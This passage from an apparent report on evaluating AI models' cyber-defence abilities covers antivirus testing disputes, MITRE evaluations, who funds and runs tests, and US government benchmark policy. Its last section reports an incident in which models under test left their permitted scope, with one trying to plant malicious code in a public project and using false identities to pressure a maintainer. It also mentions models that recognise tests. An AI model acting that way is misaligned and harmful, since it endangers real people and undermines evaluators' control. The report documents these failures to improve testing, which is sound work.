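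According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike said that NSS Labs had used an account associated with a reseller, and that CrowdStrike suspended access as soon as it found out. The suspension may have been one reason the test was incomplete.

The court refused to block the report because CrowdStrike hadn't shown that publication would cause it irreparable harm. NSS Labs published it the next day and gave Falcon a "Caution" rating, which only one other vendor received. The free version was short, and CyberScoop reported that a subscription to the full report could cost more than $12,000.

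Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs retracted the result in May 2019 as part of a confidential settlement, after the rating had been public for 27 months. The case shows that a vendor may fail to stop publication and still get a retraction. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how far NSS Labs was correcting a mistake and how far it was conceding to end the lawsuits, so the retraction doesn't settle whether the original test was sound.

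### The rules for testers and vendors

AMTSO adopted general principles for testing in 2008. In May 2017, three months after the court case began, its members advanced a draft standard. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) attributes the move to "several recent controversies in published tests", presumably including this one.

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out what each side must do. The tester has to:

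- notify vendors at least five business days before the test;
- provide a plan that covers the purpose, method, scoring and origin of the samples;
- disclose who paid for the test, any conflicts of interest, and what other services it offers vendors;
- keep evidence for its conclusions.

A vendor can become a formal participant at no extra charge. It must then disclose any feature that interferes with accurate testing and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a specially improved test version a "golden sample". In return, the vendor can check that the tester configured its product properly and publish comments on the result.

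The standard also covers the situation that led to the CrowdStrike case. A vendor may ask a tester to leave its product out, but the tester doesn't have to agree unless the test plan offers that option.

The rules have weaknesses. They let a tester reserve previews of results, and the chance to dispute them, for clients who pay for extra services, as long as it discloses the policy. Vendors also had much more say than testers in writing the standard, since at least ten of the 15 people in the working group came from companies that sell security products and two came from testing laboratories. AMTSO warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee accurate results.

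NSS Labs objected to the notice period. In September 2018, it sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, accusing them of conspiring to boycott it. According to SearchSecurity, it argued that advance notice was like giving vendors the answers before the test. That overstates the problem, because the standard requires notice of the method and the types of threat, and describes it as unfair to show the samples to only some vendors. But a vendor that knows the dates can still prepare for them, and a rule against changing a product to influence a test is hard to enforce.

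The courts never resolved the question. CrowdStrike's part of the case ended with the settlement. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec, says the court granted Symantec's motion to dismiss in August 2019. NSS Labs filed a new version in October and dropped it in December.

Testers still use a later version of the standard, though many vendors don't claim the rights it gives them. In a test that the laboratory MRG Effitas began in May 2026, two vendors became formal participants and six did not, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026).

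### MITRE's tests without a ranking

MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018. Its staff choose a real group of attackers, study the group's tools and methods, and recreate them in an attack on a simulated network, as Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Vendors volunteer their products and install them beforehand.

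In the detection test, the attack runs to the end without interference, and MITRE records how much each product recognised at every step. These were the categories in the 2022 round, with the parcel company's intruder as an example:

| Category | What the product reports when the intruder connects to the file server |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A connection took place |
| General | The connection was malicious |
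| Tactic | The intruder was trying to move to another machine |
| Technique | The intruder did so by signing in with a stolen password |

MITRE also marks alerts that came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's configuration. Separate protection tests allow the products to block the attack.

MITRE publishes its results publicly. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, they include no "scores, rankings, or ratings", but vendors advertise their own. After the 2024 round, Microsoft advertised "100% detection coverage" and said its product had been "industry-leading" for the sixth year in a row. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% detection at the technique level in its last two rounds.

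Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, compared one such claim with MITRE's data. CrowdStrike had claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round, but those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones:

| What is counted | CrowdStrike's result |
|---|---|
| Steps covered, according to CrowdStrike | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Substeps that the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
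| Substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

The researchers say the "100%" claim contradicts the results. It could still be literally true if a step counts as covered when the product records any part of it, but a buyer would be unlikely to read it that way.

The 37% isn't necessarily a bad result either. Many parts of an attack look like normal administration, and a product that raised an alarm at each of them would overwhelm a security operations center. In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per attack, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* explains that the products with few alerts didn't necessarily detect less, because they grouped related alerts into single cases. That round also included a test of only harmless activity, in which Cybereason, despite raising few alerts in the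 attack tests, wrongly blocked something, as did Cynet and Sophos.

Ranking the products would require deciding how much each of these things matters, and MITRE leaves that to the reader. Forrester, a research firm that advises buyers, reports that many security staff struggle to interpret the results. Publishing detailed results without a summary is careful, but the summaries most people see will then come from the vendors' marketing departments. Publishing a few plainly defined figures, such as the share of substeps that raised an alarm and the number of false alarms, would make misleading claims easier to spot without naming a winner.

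How MITRE divides an attack can also affect how good a product looks. In 2022, it split steps that had formed one continuous attack in the detection test into separate protection tests. Only 12 of 22 products blocked a short attack whose two steps both copied system information, while 21 blocked a longer one that began with a malicious document. Shen, Li and colleagues think the isolated steps gave the products too little evidence to act on. The short attack also used stealthier methods, which could explain part of the difference. Testing steps separately may make a defender look worse than it is, although it can exaggerate how dangerous an attacking model is.

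#### Three large vendors leave

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the 2025 round, which had 11 participants (MITRE, 2025). SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks both published statements about their decision. Participation had already fallen from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, according to Techzine.

All three companies said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. SentinelOne (2025), for example, said it would "prioritize our product and engineering resources on customer-focused initiatives". MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave a fuller explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that taking part uses a lot of staff time, and conceded that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far. He also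 acknowledged that MITRE had stopped holding a yearly forum for planning the test with vendors, which it intended to revive for 2026.

Others blamed the publicity. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily to get good press. These explanations are compatible, and they don't show that the three absent products would have done badly. But without those products, the results are less useful to a company choosing between, say, Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

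NSS Labs tested a product against its vendor's wishes and ended up in court. MITRE relied on vendors to volunteer, so it risked having them withdraw.

### What carries over to AI models

AMTSO has started to apply its experience to AI, mainly to products that protect AI systems. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan for such products and follows AMTSO's standard. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which it adopted in September, cover protections for AI agents. Testing whether a model can investigate the parcel company's break-in is a different task, though much of the older testing practice would suit it.

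The rules for disclosing payments in security product testing apply almost unchanged to tests of AI models. An evaluator should name the test's sponsor and disclose any fees from the developer for other services or for the right to advertise a score. Advance notice is also useful if the evaluator announces the method to every developer at the same time and keeps the tasks secret. A developer could then point out a badly configured tool before the test without learning the answers.

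Choosing fresh samples is harder for tests of AI models than for tests of antivirus products. An antivirus laboratory can treat vendors equally by running their products at the same time, but AI models tested at the same time may have training data that ends months apart. The test incidents therefore have to be newer than the most recent training data of any model in the comparison.

Of the methods used to test security products, false-alarm testing applies most directly to AI models. Evaluators can add it earlier than MITRE did, which began recording alert volume only in 2024, six years after its first round of testing.

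Some older security products, like AI models, changed too often for tests to be repeated exactly. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) warned that testers can't freeze a product that relies on online services, so they can't rerun a test under the same conditions. But a dispute that takes 27 months to settle would outlast several generations of models, so an evaluator would have to resolve disputes within weeks.

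Products can also recognise tests. AMTSO's standard requires participants to disclose features that treat files differently because of file or folder names that testers are known to use. The vendor can disclose such a feature because somebody has to program it. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise a test during training without its developer intending it, so a duty to disclose isn't enough and the evaluator has to look for signs that the model recognises the test.

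Variation between runs makes disputes over AI models' results more difficult. When an antivirus vendor disputes a sample, both sides can examine the same file, but a model that failed a disputed task may pass it on the next try. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at every task. If the evaluator reran each failure once at the developer's request, the score would rise from 50% to about 75% without any improvement in the model. The evaluator should uphold a dispute only if there was a fault in the task, the tools or the grading, and should then rerun that task for every model.

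The harness is the largest difference between testing models and testing antivirus products, which come as complete packages. MITRE labels alerts that depended on a configuration change, and an evaluator could make a similar distinction by testing every model in the same harness, letting each developer submit an improved one, and publishing the two scores separately. Buyers could then see how much of a good result depends on software they would have to obtain or build.

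## Who runs the tests, and who should

Government institutes, commercial evaluators, security companies, universities and contest organisers test AI models' security skills. Security companies and universities have built most of the public tests of defence. The evaluators with the best access to unreleased models mostly test how well models attack systems.

### Who tests now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) calls AISI a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters to measure skills that ordinary customers never see. Most of the cyber tests in its publications list measure attack skills. The exceptions include work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI, and the search of AISI's own cloud platform, which compared methods rather than models.

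Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI and AISI's joint test of Kimi K3 measured the model's ability to attack computer systems. Neither institute sells anything, but both rely on developers to cooperate. Three large vendors dropped out of MITRE's product tests in 2025, and developers could similarly stop giving access to an institute that published many unwelcome results.

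Irregular works even more closely with developers. Its platform can connect to a model or its harness at several stages of development, and Irregular says several leading developers use the results, presumably as paying customers. Its security tasks cover attack: finding and exploiting flaws, moving through simulated networks, and evading software that detects intruders. The evasion tasks include a defence but score only the attacker. Vals AI also builds attack benchmarks, according to Axios. Among the commercial evaluators, Artificial Analysis is unusual in having a defensive index.

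CrowdStrike, Cisco, Microsoft, Simbian and depthfirst have built or helped build defence tests, and they all sell security products. Universities have built other tests, sometimes with a company, as with ExCyTIn-Bench and SecRespond. Public contests such as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge test whole systems that the entrants build.

| Tester | Access | Money | Main interest | Mostly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
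| Government institutes | Unreleased models, sometimes with filters off | Public funds | National security | Attack |
| Commercial evaluators | Varies; Irregular works directly with developers | Customers | Repeat business | Attack, except Artificial Analysis' index |
| Security companies | Released or restricted models, and their own telemetry | Product sales | Showing that their products are needed | Both |
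| Universities | Mostly released models | Grants and company partners | Publishable research | Both |
| Public contests | Systems that entrants submit | The organiser | New techniques | Finding and repairing flaws, in DARPA's case |

Attack tests get most of the attention partly because developers and governments want to know how dangerous a model is before release. Attack tests are also easier to grade. Irregular says it avoids tasks whose result depends on expert judgement. This rule makes sense for attack tests, but it excludes much defensive work, such as an analyst's account of how an intruder moved through a network.

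### The case for government

In a post quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the US government brings "unique visibility into security threats and critical infrastructure risks". It also has classified systems that companies can't use. Lehane speaks for a company whose models the government tests, but his point applies well to defence. A government knows about intrusions that nobody has made public, and could use them to build tests that no model had been trained on. This would solve much of the contamination problem.

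Governments can also order their own agencies to supply logs, and with the right laws they could require developers to supply models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports a government review of leading models in the 30 days before release, but would focus it on dangerous capabilities, including helping with cyberattacks and trying to manipulate evaluators.

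The main objection is secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect, but points out that it also keeps the results from many security staff at infrastructure companies. A parcel company, for example, couldn't use the results to choose a model for sorting its alerts.

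Another problem is that a government body may have the authority to run a test but too few experts to run it well. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shares responsibility for the government's new testing process. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

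### The case for security companies

Security companies hold records of real intrusions. CrowdStrike says it observes trillions of events a day across its customers' systems, and that AI developers "lack the same access to operational threat intelligence". A model that does well on a simulated attack may do poorly on a real company's logs, and CrowdStrike is much better placed than a university to test for this.

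CrowdStrike also makes a good argument for testing more than whether models can find flaws. It cites a Verizon report in which 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw. That was the most common way in, but the other 69% began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords or phishing. Testing only whether models can find flaws would show little about how well they defend against those.

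CrowdStrike warns of "agenda capture", meaning that benchmarks "often reflect the research priorities of those who create them". For example, developers worry about misuse, so the evaluators they work with test how well models attack. Another example is *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole praises AI's value for detecting and responding to intrusions, but the tasks he names for future evaluations are finding flaws, exploiting them and keeping a foothold in a system.

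The warning applies equally to CrowdStrike, which sells detection, investigation and knowledge about attackers. It proposes that tests should measure detection and investigation, use real telemetry and suit the individual customer, and says it is "positioned to define how AI should be measured". All three proposals are reasonable, but they favour a company with a large store of telemetry and services to sell. CrowdStrike has also been in a dispute with NSS Labs, an independent tester, over tests of its own product.

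One of CrowdStrike's complaints is that leading models now score close to the maximum on public benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks poor for comparing them. That has happened on several attack tests, but the published scores on two sets of defence tests, CyberSOCEval and Turing's repair tasks, still left plenty of room to measure progress.

### The case for universities and non-profits

Universities and non-profits have been the most open about how they test. CSIS wants reviews to be "as transparent as possible to companies and the broader public", partly because openness lets experts share their findings and makes reviews more predictable for developers.

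CSIS would leave review before release to the government and have a wider group review models afterwards. It recommends more public money for academics, charitable money for non-profits and perhaps a new research centre with access to models' training data, algorithms and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Defence testing fits well with review after release, because overrating a model's defensive ability does harm once customers start relying on it, and customers need scores for the version they can buy.

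Universities' main weaknesses as testers are data and staff, which are security companies' main strengths. Universities rarely have a year of a real company's logs, and CSIS notes that few people have the right technical skills and almost all of them work in the private sector.

### The case for a joint body

The National Academies call for public–private collaboration to build "shared frameworks, standards, and evaluation infrastructure", but they don't say who should own it or how it should work. Collaboration is attractive because no single organisation has everything a good defence test needs. Government knows about secret intrusions, security companies hold telemetry, developers control the models, and universities are used to publishing methods for others to check.

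A joint body can also reflect its members' priorities. Axios reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The benchmark measures the consequences of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. This is useful work on misuse, as one would expect from a group of developers. A body that included hospitals, utilities and overworked security teams would probably have started with something else.

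Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. Testing models isn't its job, but it could produce evidence about how well they defend systems. If it recorded which model reported each flaw, whether the report was correct and how long the repair took, it could answer questions that Project Glasswing's public figures leave open.

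### Independence against access to data

The organisations with the most realistic data usually have something to sell. Outsiders can avoid that conflict of interest, but they often have to build their tests from staged attacks.

A security company's test can be biased even if the company behaves honestly, because somebody has to decide which records in the telemetry are malicious. If the answer key comes from the company's own detection product, a model scores well by agreeing with the product, and a model that finds an intrusion the product missed may even lose points for a supposed false alarm. The Cyber Defense Benchmark similarly rewards agreement with the detection rules that make up its answer key.

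Having one organization supply the data and another design the test would help. A security company could keep the telemetry on its own machines while an independent evaluator chose incidents at random, had outside analysts label them and decided in advance how to score the answers. Using incidents from several security companies would be even better, since each company's software records different things. If a model found 70% of the intrusions in one company's records and 45% in another's, buyers would know that its performance depended heavily on which company's software they already used.

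Confidentiality makes independent testing harder. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so testing it on real telemetry means sending customers' records to the developer. Hugging Face avoided this by running an open model in-house, but evaluators can't do that with the leading closed models. Removing names and passwords from the logs helps, though it may also remove clues that an analyst would use.

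### Who pays

A developer that pays for a test can influence the published result without asking anyone to cheat. Suppose a developer hires five honest evaluators to test the same model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the published score will be about 5.8 points too high on average. The evaluators could prevent this by announcing each test before they run it and insisting that every result be published.

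Repeat business creates a subtler problem, because an evaluator that depends on a few large developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Antivirus laboratories depend in much the same way on the vendors they grade. The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, pools the industry's money instead. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. Pooling makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but the industry still chooses what to fund.

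The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models and government agencies make the final decision. Outside organisations run these centres for the US government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a centre at MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

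The proposal does more to make testing independent of developers' money than of government. The candidates already work under contracts with the US defence department, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that decides which models the executive order covers. A centre might hesitate to contradict an agency so close to its main customer. The proposal would still improve on the present arrangement, in which the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the standard and also decides which models meet it.

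Buyers could also pay for testing. A few hundred companies the size of the parcel company could share the cost of one good test, and they have the strongest interest in an accurate answer. But each would rather wait for the others to pay, particularly if the results are free to read. Public money is the usual solution to that kind of problem.

### Getting into restricted models

GPT-6 Cyber scored highest on both groups of attack tasks in Cisco's Sec-ACE. Cisco has published the test's code and tasks, but evaluators without access to GPT-6 Cyber can't reproduce that model's scores. The developer of a restricted model therefore decides who can check its results.

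Under the executive order, developers can also work with the US government to select "trusted partners" who get leading models early. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. Unlike a power company, a university that wants to test the model has no obvious claim to be included. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has published no selection criteria and suggests that NIST write some based on what each partner does. The criteria could list independent evaluation as one of those functions.

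Early access is useful only if testers have enough time to use it. The order lets the government have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a single copy of the test's network could host about 17 runs in 30 days. Using several copies at once would allow more runs, but testers also need time to read the transcripts and rerun faulty tasks.

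An evaluator also needs the right to publish, and access to the version that ordinary customers will get as well as the restricted one.

### What became of the US classified benchmark

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. IBM reports that an earlier draft would have asked for 90 days of access instead of 30. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

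On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't release it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

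According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on White House meetings said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models limits the framework's value to defenders, who may need a model they can run on their own machines. Open models are also fairly close to closed ones in cyber ability. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

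The government was getting early access to models before it finished the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. According to Axios, leading developers had complained that this testing was improvised, which gave them a reason to want a framework. Smaller developers and outside evaluators wanted one for the same reason, but they couldn't read the one the government wrote.

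The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its complaint alleges that new models were already going through the secret review (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right also called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

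It is unclear whether the benchmark measures defence at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to assess how models might be used for both defence and attack. The order's wording, "advanced cyber capabilities", could cover both. But the benchmark is meant to identify models that need government attention before release, and skill at a defensive task such as sorting alerts would be an odd reason to flag one. The benchmark seems more likely to be an attack test with some flaw-finding tasks.

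The order leaves the decisions mainly to intelligence and security officials. NIST staff have published much of the government's advice on running evaluations, but the agency is only consulted on the design of the process. The order doesn't name it among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about individual models. This arrangement makes sense for secrets about attack, but it wouldn't suit a defence test, because the people choosing a model need to see the results.

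### Standards and audits

Neither the executive order nor the later White House accord requires anyone to test a model's defensive skill. The existing guidance for evaluators, from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to run a test well, but not which defensive jobs a model should be able to do, or how well. AMTSO's standard has useful rules about disclosure and notice, but AMTSO wrote it for tests of anti-malware products, not AI models.

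Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories promise controls to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems they shouldn't reach, and an internal team to check that the controls work.

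CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor could approve every one of these controls without learning whether the model can tell a theft from a nightly backup. The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which again raises the problem of who pays. The accord could still help defence testing indirectly, because an auditor with access to a developer's internal records could confirm which version of a model an evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the developer had held back any results.

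### When models under test reach outside systems

Evaluators have also become a source of risk. In late July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, AISI found that models in one of its attack tests had acted against real people and organisations.

AISI had given its models internet access to download tools, so they hadn't escaped. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the test's 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

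Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This weakens the comparison and shows that one run can contaminate the next through the open internet.

The unpermitted behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within an hour. By the measures used in live defence tests, AISI contained the incident quickly but took up to three days to detect it. It has since accepted several changes:

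| Weakness in the test | What AISI says it will do |
|---|---|
| Internet access was on by default | Justify each decision to allow it, and control network access more finely |
| General security monitoring noticed the problem only afterwards | Watch tests as they run, with the power to block actions |
| Some instructions wrongly led the model to think that no permitted solution existed | Check that every task is correctly described and solvable |
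| The design relied on models to stay within scope | Assume they may not, and limit what they could do |

AISI is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans to have METR carry out an independent review. In October it published an update on its new security measures and the work that remained. AISI made these commitments publicly, but no law requires other evaluators to follow them. The signatories of the White House accord have accepted a related duty to monitor their models for unexpected access to outside systems.

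Better instructions might have prevented some of the behaviour, since nobody had told the models to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone. But instructions alone wouldn't be enough, because AISI found that models sometimes went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Strict isolation in a sealed network makes a test less realistic. David Slater, whose company Armadin tests security with AI agents, told Axios that models' attempts to break out are also making isolated tests harder to run.

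Many defence tests can avoid most of this risk. A model that searches recorded logs or a copied disk needs no internet access, and an evaluator can supply a saved copy of any reference material. Repair tests can usually run offline too. Live tests need more care because they put an attacking model on the network, and because a defending model might overstep, for instance by trying to break into the machine an attack seems to come from.

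Real telemetry needs protection even when the model only reads it. Logs from the parcel company could contain working passwords and customers' addresses, and a model with internet access could send this data out or try to use it. So a security company that offered its customers' records for a test would have to control the evaluator's network as tightly as the evaluator controls the answer key.
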